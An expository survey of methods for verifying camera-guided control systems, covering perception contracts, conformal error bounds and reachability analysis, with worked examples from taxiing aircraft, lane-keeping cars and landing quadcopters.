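# Verifying camera-guided control systems with statistically tested models of perception

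## The control loop and why images resist verification

In a camera-guided control system, a camera records an image, a neural network uses the image to estimate the vehicle's position, and a controller turns the estimate into a steering or braking command. Verifying such a system means proving mathematically that it never enters a state its designers count as unsafe, such as leaving the runway. Test drives can reveal failures but cannot provide this proof.

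Researchers can already verify many controllers that receive position and speed directly. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that the camera-based case "remains largely open". The main obstacle is that nobody can write down which images the camera may produce.

### One turn of the loop

The standard example in this literature is a Cessna 208B taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second in the X-Plane flight simulator. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a small neural network to guide the aircraft using images from a camera on its right wing. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, then used the same aircraft as a verification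 problem.

The aircraft's state consists of its crosstrack position p, the distance in metres to one side of the centreline, and its heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the runway. The environment is everything else that affects the image, including the sun, the clouds, the paint, and how far the aircraft has rolled down the runway, which determines whether a centreline dash or a gap is in view. State and environment together produce an image, and the remaining steps of the cycle follow in a fixed order. The whole cycle is called the closed loop.

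| Step | In general | On the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Image | oₖ = P(xₖ, eₖ) | Wing camera picture, shrunk to 8 × 16 grey pixels |
| Estimate | yₖ = N(oₖ) | Estimates p̂ and θ̂ |
| Control action | uₖ = h(yₖ) | Steering angle φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂ |
| Next state | xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) | p becomes p + 0.25 sin θ; θ becomes θ + 0.05 tan φ |

Here x is the state, e is the environment and k is the step number. N is the perception network, the neural network that turns an image into an estimate of the state. The constants in the last row come from a time step of 0.05 seconds, a speed of 5 metres per second and a distance of 5 metres between the front and back wheels. The controller sets a new steering angle once a second and holds it until the next update.

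Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres off the centreline and points straight ahead. With a perfect estimate, and with angles in degrees, the steering law gives φ = −1.48, and the nose turns towards the centreline at about 1.5 degrees per second. If the network returns 1 metre instead of 2, the aircraft turns half as fast. The difference between the estimate y and the true value x is the estimation error v, so y = x + v. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write their loop this way so that a single term contains all the uncertainty about the camera and the network.

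Of the four functions in the table, only P, the map from the world to the picture, has no formula. The function f comes from physics, an engineer wrote h, and N is a long but explicit formula.

### What a verifier computes

The reachable set Rₖ contains every state the system can be in after k steps, from any permitted starting state and under any sequence of environments. The system is safe through step k if none of the sets R₀ to Rₖ contains an unsafe state. Computing these sets exactly is usually too hard, so verifiers compute larger sets that contain them, called over-approximations. If the over-approximations contain no unsafe states, the system is safe through step k. If they do contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may not be able to reach those states.

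An analysis of this kind is sound, meaning that it never classifies a system as safe when the model it analyses is unsafe. This guarantee applies only to the model and does not establish that the model resembles the runway.

Checking the network inside the loop requires a separate tool, called a neural network verifier. The verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It proves that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output, returns an input that does, or runs out of time. One can find the smallest and largest outputs over the input set by running the verifier repeatedly with different output thresholds.

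Many leading tools use bound propagation, which *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends from single networks to whole loops. The tool bounds each layer's output above and below by linear functions of the input. These bounds are exact for layers that only multiply and add but loose at nonlinear units. For example, a common unit computes max(0, z). If z can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the tightest straight line above this function is (z + 1)/2, which allows a value of 0.5 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. If the bounds are too loose to decide the question, the tool splits the input set, or treats a unit's two regimes as separate cases, and tries again on each piece.

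*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) calls a question open-loop if it concerns one pass through the network, and closed-loop if it concerns how the network and the vehicle act on each other over time. Going from open-loop to closed-loop verification is fairly simple when the controller's only inputs are p and θ. Katz and colleagues divide the range of each variable into 128 intervals, which gives 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a network verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle. The sine and the tangent both increase over the relevant range, so putting the extreme values into the equations of motion gives a box that contains every possible next state. Every cell the box overlaps counts as reachable, and the procedure repeats from those cells. Once the set of reachable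 cells stops changing, it holds for all later times as well.

Each round adds more slack. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that running a controller at a higher frequency therefore shrinks the region that these methods can prove safe, even though it normally improves the controller.

Software that implements a sound method can still give wrong answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the thirteen tools in the field's annual competition returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a required counterexample. Among these eight, the number of such answers ranged from 1, for the winner, to 955, for an early prototype. Most verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs in rounded arithmetic. Ordinary engineering can reduce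 these defects, but images pose a different kind of problem.

### Why the method fails on pixels

If the controller takes the image as input instead of the two state variables, it has 128 inputs, one for each pixel. Even splitting each pixel's range in half gives 2¹²⁸ cells, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Julian and colleagues had already simplified the images drastically, starting from colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels, cropping out the sky and the aircraft's nose, and shrinking the rest.

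Size alone might not prevent verification, since bound propagation needs no grid over the pixels. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its questions let all 150,528 pixel values vary at once. But every such question starts from a set of inputs that somebody has specified. For the aircraft, the set would have to contain every image the camera might record from a given cell, in any light and weather and with the paint in any condition. Katz and colleagues observe that this would mean defining "all images in pixel space that look like a runway", and no such definition exists.

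The set of images allowed in verification has to depend on the state, and that dependence is the missing function P. If all 8 × 16 images were allowed in every state, even a perfect network would fail the test, regardless of computing power. The set would include images that the camera properly records 5 metres to the other side of the centreline, and for those a good network should return a quite different position.

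For simple scenes, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) derives sound bounds on every pixel by splitting the scene into its objects, moving each one geometrically and recombining them into an image. The demonstrations are standard toy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where a few drawn shapes make up the whole scene, and a scene like a runway at dawn is harder to model this way.

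Verifiers mostly check images for robustness to small perturbations. They take one recorded image, let every pixel change by at most δ, and prove that the output changes by less than ε. This property is precise, but it is a poor substitute for safety, which depends on a whole sequence of images that the vehicle's own motion helps to produce.

Limiting how much each pixel can change also fails to separate realistic changes to an image from contrived ones. Julian and colleagues searched for sequences of pixel changes that would drive the aircraft off the taxiway, and found one that changed no pixel by more than 0.028 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Such patterns have to be chosen with great care, since with random patterns of up to 0.035 the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centre. A shadow changes a coherent patch of the picture by far more than either amount. A δ small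 enough to verify therefore excludes shadows, while one large enough to include them would also admit a great deal of contrived noise.

Shadows can disrupt camera-guided control. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system from Boeing, in more than 4,000 simulated runs with varied weather, time of day and starting position. The aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1 per cent of the runs. TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light and at an intersection where the markings were obscured. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated as the plane's own shadow moved across the image, and the fluctuations disappeared when the team stopped rendering shadows. Tyre marks had a negligible effect.

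In the same study, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met its requirement every time, so the failures came from errors in the estimates rather than from the steering law.

### Replacing the camera with something smaller

The steering law uses only the estimate, not the image, so a proof about the loop needs only a description of how far the estimates can be from the true state. Researchers therefore replace the camera, the perception network or both with a simpler model called a perception abstraction. It may be a set of allowed estimates for each true state (a perception contract), a bound on the estimation error computed from held-out data (a conformal bound), a table of error rates, or a generative network that produces images from the state and a few extra inputs. Researchers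 compare the abstraction with recorded data to check whether the real perception system agrees with it, a property called conformance. Then they run a sound analysis of the loop with the abstraction in it.

A loop with a single state variable x shows how the controller and the estimation error each affect the state. At each step, the controller subtracts half of its estimate of x, with the aim of bringing x to zero. The next state is therefore x − 0.5y, where y = x + v is the estimate and v is the estimation error. Substituting for y gives 0.5x − 0.5v.

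Suppose |v| is never more than 0.4 and |x| is at most 1 at the start. After one step, |x| is at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The bound is 0.55 after two steps, 0.475 after three, and 0.4 + 0.6 × (½)ᵏ after k steps. It tends to 0.4, the same as the bound on the perception error, so the controller cannot guarantee a smaller |x| than that. The intervals given by these bounds are the exact reachable sets, because x can take every value inside them.

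Suppose an analysis of the same loop records only that x lies between −1 and 1 and that y lies between −1.4 and 1.4, and drops the fact that y follows x. Then x − 0.5y could be as large as 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. The next bound is 2.75, and the bounds grow without limit. The analysis is sound because every bound is correct, but the bounds are too loose to show that the loop settles down. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, trace part of the slack in the earlier taxiing analysis to the same loss of the link between the state and the control action computed from it.

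Neither calculation uses an image. The effects of lenses, clouds and network weights enter only through the premise that |v| is at most 0.4. If that premise holds, the conclusion follows mathematically. Whether it holds is an empirical question, and data can answer it only probabilistically.

### Probability and confidence

Those answers tend to include two numbers that are easy to confuse. The first is a probability over runs, the fraction of all future taxi runs in which something goes wrong, with the starting position and conditions drawn afresh each time. The engineers never observe this true failure rate, so they have to infer a limit on it from a finite test, which may have been lucky. The second number is a confidence over datasets. If the engineers could repeat the entire exercise many times, the confidence would be the fraction of tests in which the stated limit was true.

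Julian and colleagues ran 400 random simulations of their undisturbed controller. Twenty seconds in, the aircraft was at most about 1 metre from the centreline in every run. If a run counts as a failure when the aircraft is off the taxiway at that point, none of the 400 runs failed. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.75 per cent, 400 independent runs would produce no failures about one time in twenty, since 0.9925 to the power 400 is about 0.05. The data therefore show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.75 per cent. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent raises this limit to about 1.15 per cent.

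Authors do not always distinguish these terms. Geng and colleagues give their reachable sets a "confidence" of 1 − α, but in their theorem they define it as a probability over random starting states and random perception errors, so it is a number of the first kind.

Both numbers apply only to runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. The 400 simulations covered 9 am to 3 pm under four kinds of cloud, so they put no limit on the failure rate at dawn.

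## Perception contracts as sets of allowed estimates

A perception contract gives, for each true state x of the vehicle, a set M(x) of estimates that the perception network is allowed to return. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by two conditions. Conformance requires that the real camera and network always produce an estimate in M(x) over a stated range of states and environments. Correctness requires that the closed-loop system stays in its safe set for any sequence of estimates allowed by M(x).

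If both conditions hold, and the stated range includes every state the real system reaches, the real system is safe. The system starts in a state that the analysis covers. Conformance guarantees that the first estimate is in M(x), so the next state is also covered, and the same argument applies at each later step. The proof requires knowing roughly where the system goes beforehand, but in practice a crude outer limit on the states is enough to begin with, and the proof then gives a much tighter one.

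Correctness involves only M, the controller and the equations of motion, which all have formulas, so a sound analysis can prove it. Conformance depends on the map from states to images, which has no formula, so Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, test it on samples instead of trying to prove it. Popular accounts can blur this difference. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports Sayan Mitra, a co-author of most of the work on these contracts, as saying that one can prove numerical limits on the uncertainty of a network's output. The technical papers prove the weaker claim that the vehicle is safe if the output respects the limits.

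### Tolerable error and observed error

In the one-variable loop described earlier, the next state is 0.5x − 0.5v, where v is the estimation error. Suppose safety means that |x| never exceeds 1. From any safe state, the next |x| is at most 0.5 + 0.5|v|, which is no more than 1 if |v| is at most 1. So 1 is the largest error that is safe at every state in that range. The perception error in that example never exceeded 0.4, which leaves a margin of 0.6.

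The tolerable error depends on the controller, the vehicle's motion and the safety requirement, so replacing the network doesn't change it. The observed error depends on the camera, the network and the images. To argue that the system is safe, engineers must show that the observed error fits inside the tolerable error. If it doesn't, they can retrain the network, change the controller or accept a weaker safety requirement.

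A single error bound understates what the loop can tolerate. At x = 0, the loop can tolerate an error of 2 in either direction. At x = 1, it can tolerate an overestimate of 3 but an underestimate of only 1, because an overestimate makes the controller push harder towards zero. In general, the tolerable estimates at state x run from 2x − 2 to 2x + 2. Any contract that keeps |x| ≤ 1 from every starting state with |x| ≤ 1 must fit inside this set.

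One can build a contract by working out which errors the control loop can tolerate and testing whether the network stays within them, or by measuring the network's errors and testing whether the loop can tolerate them.

### Letting the safety requirement set the size

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, start from the perception errors that the system can tolerate. Their main example is a small electric car, the Polaris GEM e2, keeping to its lane in a simulator. A network called LaneNet detects the lane markings, from which further processing estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. The steering law adds the heading error to a term that grows with the distance.

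The lane is 4 metres wide, and the contract covers positions within 1.2 metres of the centre and headings within 15 degrees of straight ahead. The team divides this region into 40, 80 or 160 cells and treats each cell in four steps:

1. They run the perception system on at least 300 images whose true values z\* they know, and fit a linear function Az\* + b to its estimates. This function gives the centre of the allowed set. It follows the network's bias, so the set need not be centred on the truth.
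2. An optimiser searches every state in the cell for the estimate nearest the centre that would make the next state break the requirement. The radius of the set is slightly less than that distance, to allow for the optimiser's own numerical error.
3. A program verifier, CBMC, checks the C code for the steering and the motion, with the perception system replaced by an arbitrary estimate from the set. This can catch differences between the formulas and the program, which for example computes its arctangents with a different function to avoid dividing by zero.
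4. On a separate set of test images, the team counts how often the real estimate falls inside the set.

Correctness therefore holds by construction, and the last step measures conformance, the share of test estimates that fall within the allowed sets. The images cover roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest grid, conformance was above 90 per cent in several cells, but it fell almost to zero close to the lane centre, where the car is safest.

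Containment was low in some regions because the requirement did not allow the car's tracking error to grow from one step to the next. The same difficulty arises in the one-variable loop. If |x| may never grow, the tolerable error at x = 0.1 runs only from −0.1 to 0.3, and at x = 0 no error is tolerable, so no camera could comply. Hsieh and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the formula for the tracking error while keeping the same network, and the region of low containment moved. It was a diagonal band under the original formula, a band along the lane centre when only distance counted, and a spot around the centred, aligned position when the formula was the length of the vector formed by the two errors.

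In the 2022 journal version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues replaced the requirement with a fixed upper limit on the tracking error. The failing cells at the centre disappeared, but those in two corners of the grid remained. In these corners the car is far from the centre and points away from it, and the failures do reflect danger.

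Smaller cells raised containment, partly because a linear function fits a smaller region better and partly because one bad state no longer sets the radius for a large area. Containment also rose when testing used only two-lane roads, because the estimates varied less. The team repeated the exercise with a robot that drives between rows of crops, using a different network and images from three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco. The results were similar, including the failures near the centre line.

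The journal version also gives each cell a statistical lower limit on its true containment rate. With 300 images, one can be 90 per cent confident that the true rate is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, so a measured rate of 95 per cent supports a claim of at least 88.8 per cent. The 90 per cent confidence refers to repeated sampling of the dataset and applies to each cell separately. Across 160 cells, as many as 16 of these limits could be expected to be wrong.

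Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the containment rate as the probability that the car is safe, because their test draws states and environments uniformly and a real car does not encounter them uniformly. They also ran the loop 50 times for three seconds, replacing LaneNet with random estimates from the coarsest contract, and the average tracking error was close to that of the real system. This is reassuring about typical behaviour, but an average can hide the rare estimates that matter for containment.

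### Contracts written as formulas

Astorga and colleagues allow any logical condition on pairs of a true value and an estimate, provided that acting on the estimate preserves an invariant, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. These conditions can describe a lopsided tolerance, such as the limits of 1 and 3 at the edge of the one-variable loop, which a ball around the network's typical estimate cannot. The paper's safety theorem also explicitly assumes that the equations of motion cover everything the real car and road can do, including any skidding.

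Two programs work together to find the contract. The first builds a decision tree that accepts the safe pairs recorded from the network and rejects every pair already found to be dangerous. The second, an optimiser, looks for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the pair joins the dangerous examples and the first program builds a new tree. The search ends when the optimiser finds no such pair.

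The resulting formulas can be read with some effort. In one published example, a branch of the tree applies when the errors in distance and heading, measured in metres and radians, add up to less than 0.163. On that branch, the contract requires only that the heading error be below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees) in one direction, with no separate limit in the other. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could have written such a contract by looking at the network's errors.

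They also relax the requirement near the lane centre. The tracking error may grow as long as it stays below a threshold ρ, but it must not grow above that threshold. In the one-variable loop with errors of up to 0.4, a threshold of 0.4 is just enough. For the car, setting ρ to 1 removed the false alarms at the centre, as the fixed ceiling had done. Near the lane edge, with the car pointing outwards, the training images include real failures in which LaneNet's estimates send the car off the road. No valid contract can allow those estimates in those states. For such regions, the team therefore looks for a contract that covers only the safe images. That contract describes when perception works but cannot establish that it always does.

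Astorga and colleagues report that their contracts generalised well to images recorded while the vehicles were driving themselves. Checking estimates against the contract can also reveal more than checking whether the car stayed in its lane. In some experiments the contract has to preserve the invariant at any speed from 2.5 to 3 metres per second, so an estimate that satisfies it at one speed would have been safe at the others too.

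The correctness proof has a small gap in practice. The optimiser approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns a "dangerous" pair that the tree already rejects. The team filtered out these false alarms with a second solver. When the optimiser returned only false alarms, they accepted the contract, but they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it safe in those cases.

A later variant requires convergence as well as safety. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace the invariant with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired behaviour that must shrink under every estimate the contract allows. They describe these contracts as a strict generalisation of the earlier kind.

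### Discarding conditions in which the contract fails

The method in *Refining Perception Contracts* builds a contract from the network's observed errors. It fits a centre to the network's estimates, then a radius large enough to contain a chosen fraction of the samples. A reachability tool computes where the vehicle can go under the estimates the contract allows. If the reachable set stays within the requirement, the method returns the contract. If the set lies wholly outside the requirement at some time, the method returns the starting states and environments as a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the starting states into smaller groups, discards environments in which the network's errors were large, and fits a new contract to what is left.

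In the first test, an aircraft lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres out on a 3-degree descent. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The two environmental parameters are the brightness of the ambient light (from 0.2 to 1.2) and the angle of the sun (from −0.1 to 0.6 radians). The target was for the contract to contain at least 90 per cent of estimates, with 99.9 per cent confidence. After 12 rounds of refinement, the method found a contract that contained 92.4 per cent of its samples, and a set of lighting conditions under which the reachable set met the requirement.

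The discarded conditions make physical sense. The method removed most of the very dim and very bright settings. It also removed a region with brightness 0.95 to 1.1 and sun angle 0.25 to 0.4, where the ambient light was close to normal but glare hid the runway points. It kept conditions with the same sun angle but dimmer light, where the sun helped.

Li and colleagues then ran the real perception code in new simulations and did the same for a racing drone flying through gates in fog and poor light.

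| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Target containment | 90% | 70% |
| Containment of samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Containment along new runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in retained conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in discarded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

When the aircraft was allowed a wider range of starting positions, the method returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from the region it identified broke the requirement.

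The bottom two rows of the table are good evidence that the method separates safe lighting from dangerous lighting in these simulators. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, which assumes that every estimate lies inside the contract, because a small share fell outside it in both sets of new runs. The 30 landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which about 410 fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. One landing left the computed reachable set, although it still met the requirement. The aircraft was safe partly because the control loop recovers from brief errors, and the proof does not account for that recovery.

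The stated confidence comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured rate is likely to be from the true one. This limit holds only if the samples had no part in choosing the set, but the published algorithm fits the set to the same samples that it then counts. The effect of this reuse is probably small with about 40,000 samples, and the higher containment along new runs also suggests this, but a separate test set would have avoided the problem.

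### From an estimate back to the state

In use, a vehicle has only the estimate y, not the true state x, so it cannot look up M(x). It can instead use the contract in reverse, by collecting every state whose set of allowed estimates contains y. If the perception system conforms to the contract, the true state is always in this collection. In the one-variable loop with errors of up to 0.4, for example, an estimate of 0.7 means that the true x is between 0.3 and 1.1.

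Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn such a set directly. Their network takes the vehicle's state and an estimate of an outside quantity, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the quantity's true value. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value, and also large ones, since an ellipsoid covering the whole room would never miss.

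They tried it on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres square and 5 centimetres high. Most of the perception error came from a time lag between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter's own position. The team trained the inverse contract on 5,000 measurements. The quadcopter landed if an ellipsoid was small enough to fit in the box, and otherwise moved closer and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that treated every estimate as accurate failed in nine.

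In a separate manual flight, the true position fell outside the ellipsoid in 0.19 per cent of measurements. (This figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 300 measurements that Sun and colleagues describe, since one miss in 300 would be 0.33 per cent.) Increasing the camera's buffer from one frame to five, which lengthened the lag, raised the miss rate to 11.05 per cent.

Even the low miss rate does not apply directly to landings, because it is an average over all measurements and the quadcopter acts only on those with a small ellipsoid. If the contract's errors tend to occur with small ellipsoids, those ellipsoids will miss more often than average, and repeated measuring gives the quadcopter more chances to act on one that misses. Ten safe landings are too few to rule this out.

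### Why 97 per cent inside is not containment

Suppose 97 per cent of the estimates in a test lie inside a contract. The safety theorem requires all estimates to lie inside it at every state the system reaches, and the effect of the other 3 per cent depends on where they occur.

In the one-variable loop with the contract |v| ≤ 1, two systems can both score 97 per cent on states spread evenly from −1 to 1 but differ in whether they recover from a miss. Suppose every miss is an error of −1.5. If the first system misses only when x is between 0 and 0.06, the next state is at most 0.78 and the loop recovers. If the second misses only when x is above 0.94, the next state is at least 1.22, so the first miss is a safety failure. The second system might still be safe in use if it never starts near the edge and its errors elsewhere are small enough to keep it away from there.

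Feedback can also make a rare error permanent. Suppose the contract is |v| ≤ 0.4, and the network returns 0 whenever x is between 0.50 and 0.56. This band again holds 3 per cent of the test states. An estimate of 0 makes the controller do nothing, so once a run enters the band, x stays where it is and the network breaks the contract at every step from then on. The proof bounds |x| by 0.475 after three steps, but in the real loop x stays above 0.5.

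For the same reason, the miss rate per sample does not determine what fraction of runs will contain a miss. If misses were independent and occurred in 3 per cent of samples, only about 5 per cent of 100-step runs would have none, since 0.97 to the power 100 is about 0.048. If misses cluster, most runs may have none while a few have many. Bounding the error over a whole trajectory therefore requires data from whole trajectories.

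The landing aircraft example shows how contract violations could realistically cluster. The patch of glare covers about 3 per cent of the tested range of light and sun angle. The lighting in that model stays fixed during a landing, so an aircraft that meets the glare has it all the way down. A contract that held everywhere except in the glare would pass about 97 per cent of uniformly drawn tests but would not help that aircraft.

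Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, found failures that cluster in a similar way. They used reversed contracts to correct a simulated car's estimates as it drove, and the learned sets contained the true state for 91.2 per cent of test data. Of 45 scenarios that had been unsafe without correction, 33 became safe. In the logs of the other 12, the true state fell outside the set. Nine of these 12 involved one of the three steering controllers, three involved another, and none involved the third, although all three drove the same tracks in the same weather with the same perception system. One plausible reason is that different controllers take the car through different states, so the true state falls outside the set more often with some controllers than with others.

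Reporting containment cell by cell, as Hsieh and colleagues do, exposes clusters of failures that fill a cell but can miss smaller ones. If perception fails in a patch that covers 1 per cent of a cell, there is about a one in twenty chance that none of 300 random images will come from that patch. Even when some do, the cell's measured containment will typically be about 99 per cent.

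## Error bounds that hold along a whole trajectory

A perception contract can have a different shape at every state, but many analyses need only a limit on the size of the estimation error v. The network often estimates only part of the state, g(x), such as position but not speed, so its estimate is y = g(x) + v. If |v| stays within a known bound at every step of a run, a reachability tool can treat v as an ordinary disturbance, such as wind.

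Geng and colleagues take this way of writing the loop from *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019), which treats the camera and the network together as a noisy "virtual sensor". Geng and colleagues bound v by sampling whole runs, whereas Dean and colleagues bound it by assuming that the error changes smoothly from place to place.

### Assuming that errors vary smoothly

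Suppose the network's error at a training position x₀ is 0.1, and the error changes by at most S for each unit of distance from x₀. At a nearby position x, the error is then at most 0.1 + S|x − x₀|. This bound holds at every position within a chosen radius, with no failure probability.

Dean and colleagues find S by taking a second, dense set of samples around each training point, recording the steepest slope Ŝ, and adding a margin for the gaps between samples. If no point is further than ε from a sample, and the steepest slope occurs at least a distance τ from the training point, the true slope is at most Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ, where L limits how fast the error can change between any two neighbouring points. With Ŝ = 0.5, ε = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and L = 2, the slope is guaranteed to be at most 0.75.

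More samples shrink the margin, but L and τ remain assumptions. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with ten points along each axis needs 100 samples around each training point for two state variables and 10,000 for four.

The reasoning seems circular, because the error is small near the training data, but the vehicle stays near the training data only if the error is small. Dean and colleagues avoid this circularity by designing a controller that does not react too strongly to errors. In the one-variable loop, the next state is 0.5x − 0.5v, where v is the perception error. Suppose the training data is at x = 0, where |v| is at most 0.1, and the error bound grows with distance from that point at a slope of 0.75. Then |v| is at most 0.1 + 0.75|x|. If |x| is at most 0.4, so is |v|, and the next |x| is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so a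 loop that starts in this range never leaves the neighbourhood where the bound holds.

If the slope is 1, the argument no longer holds and the loop can fail. For example, if v = −x, the network returns 0 everywhere and x never changes. Dean and colleagues prove that, for a class of systems, no weaker condition on the slope guarantees stability.

They tested the method on synthetic pictures of a moving white circle and on dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. Controllers designed under their condition kept the system near the training data. Two standard controllers designed without the condition drove the system away from the data until perception and control both failed. One of the three perception systems matched features against a database of 200 reference images. This matching can fail abruptly, which would violate the smoothness assumption, but it caused no failures under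 the new controller.

The main analysis treats the image as a function of the state alone. It can tolerate mild pixel noise, but a shadow moving across the runway changes the image without changing the state. The slope in x does not limit the resulting error. A follow-up, *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020), uses a single error bound throughout a limited region and designs the controller to keep the vehicle inside that region.

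### A bound from ranks

Conformal prediction does not assume smoothness, but its bound holds only with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers score 19 test runs, giving larger scores to larger perception errors, and then make a twentieth run. If the twenty runs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, the new score is equally likely to take any of the twenty ranks. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so with probability 95 per cent it is no larger than the largest of the 19 recorded scores.

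The engineers sort the n scores in the calibration set, the held-out data they use to compute the bound. They choose an allowed failure probability α and take the kth smallest score as the bound, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 1,500 runs and α = 0.05, k is 1,426. If there are no ties, the new score is at or below the bound with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the full proof.

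If k is larger than n, no recorded score is high enough, and the method returns an infinite bound. The bound is finite only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 runs for α = 0.05.

The argument holds for any level of network accuracy and any distribution of errors, although a poor network gets a large bound. The calibration runs and the new run must be exchangeable, and drawing them all independently from the same distribution is enough to ensure this. Reusing the training images would break the condition, because a network usually makes smaller errors on images it has already seen. Calibrating in the afternoon and driving at dawn would also break it, and such a change in the images can reduce coverage, the probability that new errors stay within the bound.

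### Coverage for one calibration set

The 1 − α coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new runs. Engineers compute the bound from only one calibration set and use it for every later run, so its coverage may be higher or lower than 1 − α.

Angelopoulos and Bates credit Vladimir Vovk with showing that coverage varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

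With 19 calibration runs and α = 0.05, coverage follows a Beta(19, 1) distribution. Its mean is 95 per cent, but about one calibration set in seven gives coverage below 90 per cent, since 0.9¹⁹ is about 0.135. With 1,500 runs, the distribution is Beta(1426, 75), with a standard deviation of about 0.56 percentage points. About one set in twenty gives coverage below 94 per cent, and just under half give less than 95 per cent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the general point that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

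Engineers can guard against an unlucky set by choosing a higher rank. With 1,500 runs, taking roughly the 1,440th smallest score instead of the 1,426th gives 95 per cent confidence that this one bound has at least 95 per cent coverage. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler but more cautious formula, which replaces α by α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where 1 − δ is the desired confidence. For the same confidence, this formula selects the 1,473rd score.

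The resulting claim includes both a probability over runs and a confidence over datasets. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) points out that several well-known applications of conformal prediction to planning and reachability provide only a guarantee that holds on average over datasets.

### From single frames to whole runs

As with perception contracts, a low miss rate per frame does not guarantee that the bound holds for a whole run. If every 90-frame run has four misses, the bound covers 95.6 per cent of frames but fails in every run.

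Engineers also cannot pool all the frames and apply the rank argument, because frames from the same run are not exchangeable. Each frame depends on what happened before it. Whole runs can be exchangeable, and so can the errors at the same step of different runs.

One approach therefore calibrates each step separately and adds up the failure probabilities. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total at 0.05 over 90 steps, each step can have a failure probability of only 0.05/90, or about 0.00056. A finite bound then needs at least 90/0.05 − 1 = 1,799 calibration runs. With exactly 1,799 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error observed at that step in any run.

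The union bound is also loose when the same runs tend to fail at several steps. If one patch of glare causes failures in ten consecutive frames, the sum counts that run ten times.

Scoring each run by its largest error at any step avoids the union bound. The rank argument then applies directly to the runs, and 19 runs are again enough for a finite bound at α = 0.05. But the bound is the same at every step, so one difficult step determines it for the whole run.

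In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) deal with this by multiplying the error at each step t by a weight wₜ before taking the largest. If the conformal bound on the largest weighted error is C, the error at step t is at most C/wₜ, so steps with larger weights get tighter bounds. An optimiser chooses the weights, which must add up to 1, to make C as small as possible.

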